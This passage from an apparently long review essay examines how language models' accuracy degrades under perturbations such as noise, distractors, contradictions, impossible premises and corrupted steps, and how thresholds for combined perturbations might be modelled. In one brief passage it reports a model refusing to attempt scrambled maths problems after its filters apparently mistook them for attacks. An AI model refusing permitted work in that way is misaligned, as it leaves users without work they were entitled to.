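The thresholds are approximate. A family has about 80 to 160 tests per level on average, all derived from the same 100 problems, and Golsefid gives no intervals for the critical levels. Answer formats may also have affected the thresholds. GPT-4o mini was instructed to return only a number, but it wrote out its steps. When the scoring program found no answer in a recognised format, it took the last number in the response, so a correct solution that ended by mentioning another number would count as wrong.

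### A false cliff at level 5

When Golsefid averages all seven families at each level, all four models seem to have the same threshold. Accuracy declines gradually up to level 4, then drops at level 5 to 65% for o4-mini, 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 41% for both GPT-4o mini and phi4-mini.

This is not a common threshold, because level 5 contains a type of test that the lower levels lack. It is where the unanswerable questions rest on an impossible premise, and three of the four models recognised only 7% to 8% of those. The average at level k is

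average accuracy at k = Σ(share of tests at k × accuracy on those tests)

with one term for each type of test. The average falls if the model does worse on some type, but it also falls if a hard type makes up a larger share of the tests. Suppose that a model gets 95% of ordinary tests right at every level and recognises 8% of impossible premises. If a third of the level-5 tests are impossible premises and the lower levels have none, the average is 95% up to level 4 and 66% at level 5. The curve has a cliff, although no perturbation became more harmful as its intensity rose.

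Golsefid attributes the drop at level 5 mainly to impossible premises. That is plausible for o4-mini. Its accuracy was at least 78.4% on paraphrases, noise, formatting and added text, so only impossible premises and conflicting instructions can have lowered its average to 65%. The explanation can't be right for phi4-mini. It recognised 47% of impossible premises, which is above its level-5 average of 41%, so those questions raised the average. Its drop must come from noise and conflicting instructions, the only other families in which it fell below its cutoff.

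Mixing perturbation types can also hide a real threshold. If one type makes up only a tenth of the tests and its accuracy falls from 95% to 40%, that drop lowers the average by just 5.5 points. Plotting each type separately avoids both problems. If a study needs an average curve, it should at least keep the same mix of types at every level.

### Why unanswerable questions don't form a scale

The five levels of unanswerable question are different reasons why a question has no answer. In this table, the examples are invented variations on Claire's omelette problem, and the last column gives the range across the four models:

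| Level | Reason | Example | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing information | The problem leaves out the number of eggs in an omelette | 92–95% |
| 2 | Fabricated evidence | The number of eggs comes from a report that does not exist | 78–90% |
| 3 | Value not yet knowable | The question asks how many eggs Claire will eat in 2050 | 36–74% |
| 4 | Fabricated entity | Claire cooks the eggs of a made-up bird | 33–67% |
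| 5 | Impossible premise | Claire eats an omelette on all nine days of each week | 7–8%, but 47% for phi4-mini |

A model that overlooks the nine-day week can calculate 3 × 9 × 4 = 108 eggs and answer "nine dozen". The arithmetic is no harder than in the original problem.

The rows are not ranked by any quantity, so their order is a matter of choice, and changing it can change a model's critical level. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini pass on missing information and fabricated evidence and fail on the rest, so their critical level could be 1, 2 or 3 depending on the order. phi4-mini fails only on impossible premises, so its critical level could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Golsefid acknowledges that these levels are categories but still gives each model a critical level, which is less informative than the share recognised in each category.

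The cutoff is also a poor fit because it depends on how well each model solves ordinary arithmetic problems. Because o4-mini is better at these, it has to recognise 78% of the questions in a category to pass, while phi4-mini has to recognise only 58%.

The low scores on impossible premises are striking because the prompt for these problems told models not to invent an answer if a question had a false premise, so a lack of permission to refuse can't explain the failures. It's less clear whether phi4-mini is better at spotting impossibility. Answerable problems came with a different prompt, so the study can't show how often phi4-mini would also refuse answerable ones given the same warning. GPT-4o mini graded all the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and no human checked the grades.

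### Chains, distractors and contradictions

Islam and colleagues used logic problems made of rules such as "If X then Y", with random names in place of X and Y. They varied one feature at a time:

- Chain length: the number of rules that a model must follow from a given fact to the conclusion. This measures difficulty rather than perturbation.
- Distractors: the number of unrelated rules that surround a four-step chain.
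- Contradiction: a statement that something in the middle of a five-step chain is false, although the chain implies that it is true. These problems also contain distractors.

Chain lengths and distractor counts ran from 1 to 128, doubling at each step. Each count had 20 trials, or 40 with a contradiction, which came before the chain in half the trials and after it in the rest. The cutoff was an absolute 95%, and testing stopped at the first failure for most models.

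Seven of the 16 open-weight models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests, and could write at most 128 tokens. The other nine were reasoning models and could write at least 6,144 tokens, enough for a long chain of thought. The first two columns of numbers give the critical chain length and distractor count, and the last gives accuracy on contradictions with its 95% interval.

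| Model | Chain length | Distractors | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | >128 | >128 | 72.5% (57–84) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 128 | 64 | 52.5% (38–67) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, larger computer | >128 | >128 | 47.5% (33–63) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, smaller computer | >128 | >128 | 71.4% (36–92) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 128 | 128 | 72.5% (57–84) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | >128 | 128 | 62.5% (47–76) |
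| Gemma 4 E2B | >128 | 128 | 67.5% (52–80) |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning version | >128 | >128 | 7.5% (3–20) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | >128 | >128 | 42.5% (29–58) |
| **Instruction-tuned** | | | |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | >128 | >128 | 0.3% (0–2) |
| Gemma 3 27B | >128 | >128 | 0% (0–1) |
| Gemma 4 12B | >128 | >128 | 0% (0–9) |
| Mistral 7B | >128 | >128 | 0% (0–9) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | >128 | 128 | 0% (0–9) |
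| Phi-4-mini | >128 | 128 | 0% (0–9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | >128 | 32 | 0% (0–9) |

Only two models fell below the 95% cutoff when chain length alone increased, and nine never fell below it with distractors. Some of these results are more certain than others. DeepSeek-R1 14B got only 65% right with 64 distractors, which is clearly below the cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B's threshold of 32 is based on two wrong answers out of 20, and the interval around its 90% accuracy includes 95%. Three of the models with no chain-length threshold got exactly 19 out of 20 right at 128 steps, so one more mistake would have given them a threshold. On the smaller computer, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only three usable trials at that length.

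The last column gives accuracy because a contradiction is either present or absent. The tests increased the number of distractors around it, and every model scored below 95% with only one. Only Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 were tested at all eight distractor counts, and together they gave the expected answer once in 640 trials.

The placement of the contradiction also mattered. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the expected answer in 90% of trials when the contradiction came after the chain and 55% when it came before. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 60% and 25%, but DeepSeek-R1 14B did better when the contradiction came first.

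### What counted as the right answer

The right answer was "True" in every chain and distractor problem and "Indeterminate" in every contradiction problem. A program that always printed "True" would therefore score 100% on chains and distractors and 0% on contradictions, and several instruction-tuned models scored almost exactly that.

It's hard to rule out that some of these models did something similar. All seven instruction-tuned models scored 100% on 128-step chains, yet with 128 tokens they had no room to write the steps out. They may have followed the chain internally, or they may have answered "True" because the problem looked like one with that answer. The three whose accuracy fell with more distractors can't have given the same answer every time. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for certain answers could explain the differences between their three kinds of problem.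 Removing a link from half of the chains, so that "True" no longer follows, would help settle whether the models follow the chain.

The prompt listed "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" as the possible answers but included no instruction to use "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so a model could notice the contradiction and still defensibly answer "True". The zeros therefore show that instruction-tuned models did not give the expected answer, but not that they missed the contradiction.

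*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) used a different convention, under which the right answer to every question about contradictory premises is "False". Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, fell from 100% accuracy on consistent problems to zero on contradictory ones. Rewriting the rules in logically equivalent forms instead left BERT and TinyLlama at or above 99%, but Qwen2 fell to 64.5%. GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56% of the questions with contradictions. It sometimes stated that a premise contradicted the conclusion and then drew the conclusion anyway.

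These results support the finding that models handle contradictions poorly, but the scores depend on which answer each paper counts as correct. A model that always answered "False" would get full marks on Bao and colleagues' contradictions and none on Islam and colleagues'.

### Are light perturbations interchangeable?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to the view that different types of perturbation do roughly equal harm. If that were so, there would be little need for a profile. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, sampling temperature or stray characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 outputs agreed.

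Accuracy on a task explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models answered 81% to 94% of the questions the same way in all 24 versions. If errors had been independent between versions, that share would have been only 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness mostly follows from mastering a task, and that light perturbations of different types are largely equivalent sources of noise.

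o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this account, since they were nearly perfect on the clean arithmetic and withstood every change of wording, format or context. But a strong link between accuracy and consistency across easy and hard tasks doesn't show that all perturbations are equally harmful to one model on one task. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, swapped letters did far more harm to Qwen3.5-9B than filler at the same rate.

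Typing errors also did the most damage in a study of a simpler task, working out what a user wants. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 28 models on this task. Lowercasing the text did no measurable harm, and swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. The loss from typing errors ranged from 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These figures come from a single random set of errors, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

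Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also restricted their claim to light changes that preserve meaning. The claim does not cover conflicting instructions or contradictory premises, which caused the most widespread failures in the profiles above.

### How an average conceals the weakest type

A model that tolerates more noise than another does not always tolerate more distractors or more conflict, so one number is not enough to rank models. For example, the threshold profiles of GPT-4o mini and phi4-mini cross. In the logic results, Mistral 7B withstood 128 distractors but never gave the expected answer to a contradiction, while DeepSeek-R1 14B failed at 64 distractors but gave the expected answer to a contradiction about half of the time.

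An average over types can therefore be misleading. Across the six families of perturbation that leave the right answer unchanged, GPT-4o mini's stability averages 85% of its baseline accuracy and phi4-mini's averages 91%. Both averages are above the 80% cutoff, but GPT-4o mini falls below it in three of the families and phi4-mini in two. Phi4-mini also has the higher average even though its lowest figure, 65% under noise, is below GPT-4o mini's lowest, 73% for extra length.

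An overall score also depends on how many tests of each type a study runs. Suppose a model gets every chain and distractor problem right and every contradiction problem wrong. It scores 89% overall (320 of 360) if testing stops after the first 40 contradiction trials, but 50% (320 of 640) if all 320 are run.

*MedDialBench* (2026) measures how well five models diagnose simulated patients whose behaviour becomes more difficult in steps. Each model had its own pattern of weaknesses, and the worst-case losses ranged from 38.8 to 54.1 points. One language model played all the patients, so the patterns could differ with human patients or another simulator.

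Numbers from different profiles are comparable only if the studies use the same cutoff and scale. The arithmetic and logic studies both tested Microsoft's phi-4-mini. Golsefid found no threshold for irrelevant context, while Islam and colleagues found one at 128 distractors, where the model still got 80% right. With a baseline of 100%, that score would also have passed under Golsefid's rule.

### Impossible premises and newer models

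Neither study tested the strongest current models. Islam and colleagues chose models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and the four models Golsefid tested all now have successors. Evidence on newer models comes from testing them on engineering problems with impossible premises.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and one in which a changed value or assumption made the situation physically impossible. The valid versions help identify models that reject valid problems too often. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems and 14 of the 30 valid ones.

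A model's ability to solve valid problems did not reliably predict its ability to reject impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected 7. The available labels also mattered. When Yang and Wang retested four models with the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect, three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

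A follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), measures how impossible a premise is on a numerical scale, which Golsefid's categories lack. Its problems set a beam's load or a spinning disk's speed a chosen percentage above the point at which the beam collapses or the disk bursts. Larger violations should be easier to notice, so the threshold is the smallest violation that a model reliably rejects, and a lower threshold is better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, including designs only 0.01% over the limit. None of the three rejected a valid design.

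Other recent models also performed unevenly across problem types, even within this narrow field. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 17 of 18 impossible disks but only 2 of 20 impossible beams, and Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of the disks and 1 of the beams. Both could calculate the limits precisely when asked for them separately. Some of the beam results may be due to an unstated assumption about the middle support, since most of the impossible beams become possible if a model assumes a stronger support.

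Yang and Wang then stated that assumption in a new set of designs and asked only whether the load or speed was feasible. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it received. Again, neither model rejected a valid design. When asked for a full set of answers about the same designs, both models accepted some of the impossible ones. A threshold for impossible premises therefore depends on the question and the permitted answers as well as the size of the violation.

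## Does a high threshold show that a model reasons well?

Researchers often treat a high critical intensity as a sign of good reasoning. The argument for this is that a model that uses the content of a problem should give the same answer with or without irrelevant text. To work out how many eggs Claire eats, for example, a model needs the number of eggs in an omelette, the days in a week and the number of weeks, and a sentence about her brother's kites changes none of these. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a model that truly understands words, symbols and operations should be resilient to changes in a problem's surface.

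The argument shows that good reasoning should lead to robustness, but we can infer good reasoning from robustness only if models that reason badly usually fail the test. A high threshold is weak evidence of good reasoning if a model can also keep its answer by recalling a familiar problem or skipping anything unusual.

### Corrupted steps and model size

If robustness comes from good reasoning, more capable models should be more robust. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested this with 13 models, ranging from Ministral 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2. They gave each model a GSM8K problem with part of a worked solution and asked it to finish. The partial solution was either correct or corrupted in one of five ways, with 100 problems for each. The last column shows how much more of its accuracy a model kept, on average, for each tenfold increase in size:

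| Corruption | Average accuracy, correct steps | Average accuracy, corrupted steps | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong sum, such as 3 + 4 = 8 | 96.4% | 78.4% | 19.4 points |
| A change of units, such as minutes to seconds | 94.8% | 86.2% | 6.5 points |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 2.6 points |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 3.1 points |
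| Unnecessary extra remarks | 97.8% | 97.4% | 0.6 points |

Larger size helped most against wrong sums. A single wrong sum lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% without one and 99% with one. The slopes are rough because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the closed models (2 trillion parameters for GPT-5.2, for instance). Size made little visible difference among the large models. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points to wrong sums and the much smaller Qwen3 235B lost 3, but with only 100 problems that gap could be chance.

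The models' written answers are more informative than the averages. In one problem, Carmen has $7 less than $40, and the corrupted step put this at $89. Gemini 3 Flash called the figure a typo, recalculated $33 and got the final answer right. This is evidence that a high threshold shows good reasoning, because the model went back to the problem to correct the step. In another problem, the corrupted step gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and the next step was to halve the result. GPT-4o mini halved 54 correctly and answered 27, but it had not checked the previous step. A low score on this test can therefore come from following the given steps without checking them.

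Some of the other results are harder to interpret. In the published example of extra remarks, the partial solution already contains the final answer, so a model only has to repeat it. Some of the losses from changed units may not be mistakes. As Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, a "how long" question often doesn't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds could be right.

### Frontier and open-weight models

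Golikov and colleagues found that scrambling problems hurt open-weight models much more than the leading closed ones. They scrambled competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 reversible ways and told the models how to undo each one. Reversing the letters of every word, for example, turns the start of Claire's problem into "erialC stae a gge-eerht ettelemo". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 3% and 8% of their accuracy, while the open-weight Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B lost 47% and 53%.

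Only part of this gap can reflect mathematical reasoning, because a model has to unscramble the text before it can solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from the unscrambling. Unscrambling also used up part of a 32,000-token limit, and running out of tokens counted as a failure.

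To remove the need for unscrambling, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models became less accurate on the last problem when others came before it, while the closed models lost less accuracy. Unscrambling ability therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between the two groups, which could reflect differences in training and computing effort as well as reasoning ability.

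A low threshold doesn't prove that a model reasons poorly, either. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on the scrambled problems, mostly because it refused to attempt them. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. The model may have been as good at mathematics as its rivals.

Stronger models are not always more robust to more ordinary perturbations. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among changes to individual words, such as typing errors or deleted small words, the most harmful lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 9.4. Padding the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks lowered the average score by at most 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal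 use.

### Agents with unreliable users and tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AgentNoiseBench* that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related. They tested 24 models as agents, which carry out tasks over several steps by talking to users and calling tools such as search engines. The users could be vague or contradict themselves, and the tools could fail or return incomplete or wrong data. They had a language model generate this noise, using instructions they had tuned to do the most harm to a strong reference agent while leaving the task solvable. The noise lowered scores by an average of 20.8%.

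In most scenarios, models with a reasoning mode switched on kept a smaller share of their score than models without one. Wang and colleagues explain that reasoning models often treat noise as a meaningful clue and build a convincing but wrong argument around it.

The detailed results are more mixed than this comparison suggests. Eight models were tested both with and without reasoning. On τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with users, six of the eight kept a larger share of their score under tool noise when they reasoned. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. Under user noise, the models were about evenly split. These results are consistent with the claim of a weak relationship, but they don't show that reasoning makes agents more fragile.

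A weak relationship is not surprising, because handling some of the noise takes skills other than reasoning. If a tool fails to return a flight's departure time, an agent can't deduce it and has to try again or look elsewhere. The argument that a high threshold shows good reasoning applies to changes that keep a problem's content intact, but a tool failure leaves out some of that content.

Most of these studies test each perturbation at only one strength, so they measure the loss at one point on the degradation curve. They don't measure the critical intensity, though they can put a bound on it. If the cutoff is 80% of baseline, five of the 13 models in *Fragile Thoughts* fall below it after one wrong sum, so their critical intensity is one. For the other eight it is higher than one, but a test at one strength can't determine how much higher.

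### Right answers from wrong steps

The main objection to the case for yes is that an answer can survive because the model ignores the change. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, produced something close to this in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve equations such as

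−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

All the copies in the main comparison learned to write the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". They differed in how often they also wrote out the resulting equation, ranging from after every operation to never.

Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced a copy's next operation with a random one while it was solving a problem. Suppose "add 5 to both sides" appears after the first step. The solution is still x = 10, since adding the same number to both sides doesn't change it, but the remaining steps must account for the extra 5. The copy that wrote every equation then had −4(2x + 13) + 5 = −127, subtracted the 5 from both sides and carried on.

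A model that carried on as if nothing had happened would divide by −4, subtract 13 and divide by 2. This would give x − 0.625 = 9.375, which still isn't solved for x. If the model then wrote "10", it would get full marks for an answer that its steps had not reached.

Without interference, the copy that wrote every equation was far better, solving 97.3% of the problems. The copy that wrote none solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% of a copy trained to answer with no steps at all. With random operations, the order reversed. These are the results when each operation had a 30% chance of replacement:

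| | Writes every equation | Writes no equations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 190 | 428 |
| Of these, with at least one random operation | 34.2% (about 65) | 79.4% (about 340) |

The weaker solver therefore looks much more robust, but its steps were less reliable. Under interference, up to 35% of its correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, compared with at most 3% for the copy that wrote every equation. Most of its correct answers still had valid steps, but getting the answer right depended less on getting the steps right.

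Nadgir and colleagues attribute this to pattern recognition, meaning that the copy took its answer from the overall look of the problem. They also checked whether the copy was reasoning properly but either skipping the random operations or silently replacing them with the right ones. They rescored the steps under each assumption, and neither assumption explained the high accuracy of the final answers.

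A further test replaced an equation partway through a correct solution with one from a different problem. Copies that often wrote equations tended to solve the new one, as they should if each step depends on the one before. Copies that rarely wrote equations were less likely to do so.

The experiment involved one small model and a narrow task, so it doesn't show how often larger models behave this way. It does show that robustness and good reasoning don't always go together, and that a model's threshold can be low because its answer depends on every step. The comparison would be even more misleading with a relative cutoff, which already makes weak models look better than they are.

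### Familiar methods on changed problems

A model can safely ignore an irrelevant change to a problem, but not one that alters the answer. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students made two small edits to each problem, one simple and one hard. The simple edit changed the answer but not the method, while the hard edit meant the original method no longer worked.

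For example, one original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 groups of neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the people on either side can present first and third in either order. This gives 20 successes out of 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders, or a probability of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly deduced that the three must sit together, but then treated the problem as the original and answered 1/12. In 20 attempts, it was right half of the time, and 30% of its errors were of this kind.

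All 18 models did much worse on the hard edits. Four of them show the range (accuracy in %):

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Sun and colleagues point out that the hard edits also made the problems more difficult, so the drop from the original to the hard edit can't be attributed to misapplied methods alone. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors by each of two models, on problems where the model had solved one of the easier versions. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 22% to 61%.

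Showing a model the original problem with its solution helped with the simple edits, as expected. With the hard edits, it led models to solve some problems they had previously failed but fail others they had solved. The net gain was under 5% for most models. Giving a model a solved case as a template for a new one could likewise make it fail a case it would otherwise have solved.

The models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models have since improved a lot on problems of this type. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard for another set of MATH problems, had a top score of 96.4% in January 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. The drop may well be larger or smaller now. But recent models' uneven results on problems with impossible premises suggest that some still overlook changes that matter.

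### Does the reasoning get worse when accuracy falls?

If a strong model's answers depended on its reasoning, perturbations that lower accuracy should also damage the reasoning. Romanou and colleagues tested for this in Claude Opus 4.5 with typing errors, deleted small words and extra spaces. A chain of thought raised the model's accuracy but only slightly reduced the loss from perturbations, which was 2.38 points with a chain of thought (from 93.02% to 90.64%) and 2.79 points without one.

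GPT-5 then graded the written reasoning from 0 to 100. Perturbations lowered the average grade by 2 to 3 points, from about 89. Answers with higher-graded reasoning were more likely to be correct, and each extra point was associated with about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, if the reported coefficient is on that scale. The drop in grades would then correspond to a loss of roughly 2 to 3 percentage points in accuracy, which is about the size of the actual loss.

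This fits the view that Claude Opus 4.5 loses accuracy because its reasoning suffers, but the grader saw the correct answer alongside the reasoning, which weakens the evidence. Although Romanou and colleagues removed the model's final answer and told the grader to ignore whether it was right, the grader could often have inferred that answer from the reasoning and marked the reasoning down for being wrong. Grades would be more convincing from a grader that didn't know the correct answer. An average also can't show how many correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and a threshold misses those cases too.

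### A paired test

To find out whether a model uses the content of a problem, researchers need to change the content as well as the surface. The model's answer should stay the same if a change preserves the meaning, and change to match if it doesn't. Huang and colleagues similarly propose that a robust model should solve problems after minor edits and also recognise when an edit has changed the problem fundamentally.

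Suppose that model C ignores every sentence added to a problem, while model D reads each one and uses it if it matters. Their answers to Claire's problem, in dozens of eggs, would be:

| Added sentence | Right answer | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Her brother owns 6 kites. | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A bus ticket costs 2 dollars. | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| She skips the omelette on Sundays. | 6 | 7 | 6 |
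| She skips the omelette on Saturdays and Sundays. | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Someone who tested only the first three rows couldn't tell the models apart. With enough stray sentences, model C would even look better, because model D sometimes makes a mistake in deciding what matters. Suppose that 100 problems give these results (accuracy in %):

| Stray sentences | C, meaning preserved | D, meaning preserved | C, meaning altered | D, meaning altered |
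|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 90 |
| 10 | 95 | 85 | 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 | 70 | 0 | 62 |

With a cutoff of 76% accuracy (80% of baseline), the usual test gives model D a critical intensity of 20 stray sentences and model C a value above 20. A paired test could instead use the lowest intensity at which accuracy on either kind of problem falls below the cutoff. Model D's value would still be 20, but model C's would be zero because it fails the altered problems even without stray sentences.

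Testing a model only on altered problems doesn't show that it reasons well either. A model that used every number in the text would account for Claire skipping Sundays, but it might also add the number of kites to the number of eggs.

Each altered problem needs a known correct answer to score against, because checking only that the model's answer has changed is too lenient. In *MATH-Perturb*, most models repeated the original problem's answer in fewer than 10% of their errors on the hard edits. Their other errors were different wrong answers, which such a check would have accepted.

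Researchers also need to distinguish a model that overlooks a change from one that can't solve the new problem. Claire's problem becomes slightly harder when she skips Sundays, because the model has to work out that she eats six omelettes a week. A useful control states the new fact from the start: "Claire eats a three-egg omelette six mornings a week." The calculation is still 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 eggs, or six dozen. If a model gets this version right but the version with the added sentence wrong, it can do the arithmetic but missed or misread the change.

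A model could pass both halves of the test and still write steps that don't lead to its answer. This matters when people rely on the steps, as a teacher might when explaining a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for agents, which counts a task as a success only if the outcome is right and every step is valid. For the equation solvers, this rule would reject up to 35% of the correct answers from the copy that wrote no equations.

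## How do separate thresholds form one boundary?

A threshold profile lists how much of each perturbation a model tolerates on its own, but one message can contain several. A customer may write in a second language, mistype some words and add irrelevant details. Whether a model copes with such a message depends on its robustness boundary, the surface in perturbation space that separates combinations that meet the cutoff from combinations that don't. For two types of perturbation with intensities x and y, the boundary is the curve

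acc(x, y) = c

where c is the cutoff. Mathematicians call a curve like this a level set. A contour line on a map is another example, since it joins points of equal height.

The profile gives only the points where the boundary meets the axes. Suppose a model falls to 80% of its baseline accuracy at 10 stray sentences with no misspellings, and at 20% misspelled words with no stray sentences. Its boundary runs from (10, 0) to (0, 20), but those two points don't determine whether the model passes with 6 stray sentences and 12% misspellings.

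### Three ways to fill in the rest

The simplest guess is that the boundary is a box, so the model passes whenever the input has fewer than 10 stray sentences and under 20% misspellings. This assumes that combining the two does no extra harm, which is optimistic when both are close to their thresholds, where each alone already lowers the model's accuracy by almost a fifth.

Another approach is to multiply the shares of baseline accuracy that the model retains under each type alone, a rule pharmacologists call Bliss independence. At the corner of the box it gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, well below the cutoff. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for image classifiers. In one example, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes give 0.504 under all three. The paper multiplies the accuracies themselves, which is only right if the baseline is 100%. If it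 is lower, the mistakes that a model makes on clean inputs count several times, so it is safer to divide each accuracy by the baseline first.

The most cautious of the three is a straight trade-off, known in pharmacology as Loewe additivity. Each type uses up part of a shared tolerance, and the model passes if

x₁/t₁ + x₂/t₂ + … ≤ 1

where x₁ is the intensity of the first type, t₁ is its critical intensity, and so on. In the example, one stray sentence uses up as much tolerance as two percentage points of misspellings.

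The table shows the results of applying the rules to three combinations, assuming that both types lower accuracy gradually, along a curve shaped like that of model A, the invented model described earlier.

| Stray sentences | Misspelled words | Box | Multiplication (share of baseline) | Straight trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | Pass | Pass (92%) | Pass |
| 6 | 12% | Pass | Pass (84%) | Fail |
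| 8 | 16% | Pass | Fail (74%) | Fail |

In this example, the safe region covers 76% of the box under multiplication and 50% under the straight trade-off. The gap widens quickly with more types. With n types, the safe region under the straight trade-off covers 1/n! of the box, which is a sixth for three types and 1/5,040 for seven. If all seven rise together, each can reach 14% of its critical intensity under the straight trade-off and 36% under multiplication.

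Whether multiplication is more lenient than the straight trade-off depends on the shape of the degradation curves. If every extra sentence removes the same fraction of the remaining accuracy, and misspellings behave in the same way, the two rules give the same boundary. If the first few sentences cause most of the accuracy loss, multiplication gives the smaller safe region. With a curve as steep as model B's, which stays flat and then drops sharply, multiplication allows both types to reach 91% of their critical intensities, nearly as much as the box allows. Multiplication therefore requires the whole degradation curve for each type, while the box and the straight trade-off require only the profile.

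The best rule depends on how the perturbations cause harm. Five sentences about kites and five about bus tickets are simply ten stray sentences, so the model should retain 80% of its baseline. The straight trade-off gives this figure, while multiplication gives 89%. Multiplication makes more sense if the two types cause unrelated failures.

The combined effect also depends on which problems the model fails under each type. At the corner, each type alone makes the model fail a fifth of the problems it could otherwise solve. If both types affect the same problems, the model retains 80% of its original accuracy under the combination, as the box shape implies. If they affect entirely different problems, it retains 60%, and if the overlap is due to chance, it retains 64%. The combination may also make the model fail problems it solves under each type alone, in which case it can retain less than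 60%.

### Interactions

An interaction is a departure from whichever rule researchers take as neutral. One formula can describe many of the possibilities. If u and v are the two intensities as fractions of their critical values, the boundary could be

u + v + kuv = 1

When k is 0, this is the straight trade-off. When k is −1, the equation becomes (1 − u)(1 − v) = 0, which is the box. A positive k means the types do extra harm together. For k = 3, the model reaches the cutoff when both types are at a third of their critical intensities. When k is below −1, one perturbation protects the model against the other, and the boundary bulges out beyond the box.

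Studies of combined perturbations use "additive" for different rules. If two perturbations each lower accuracy from 100% to 80% on their own, some studies add the losses in percentage points and predict 60% accuracy when both are applied. Others multiply the remaining accuracies and predict 64%. A measured accuracy of 62% would be better than expected under the first rule and worse than expected under the second.

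### Difficult patients

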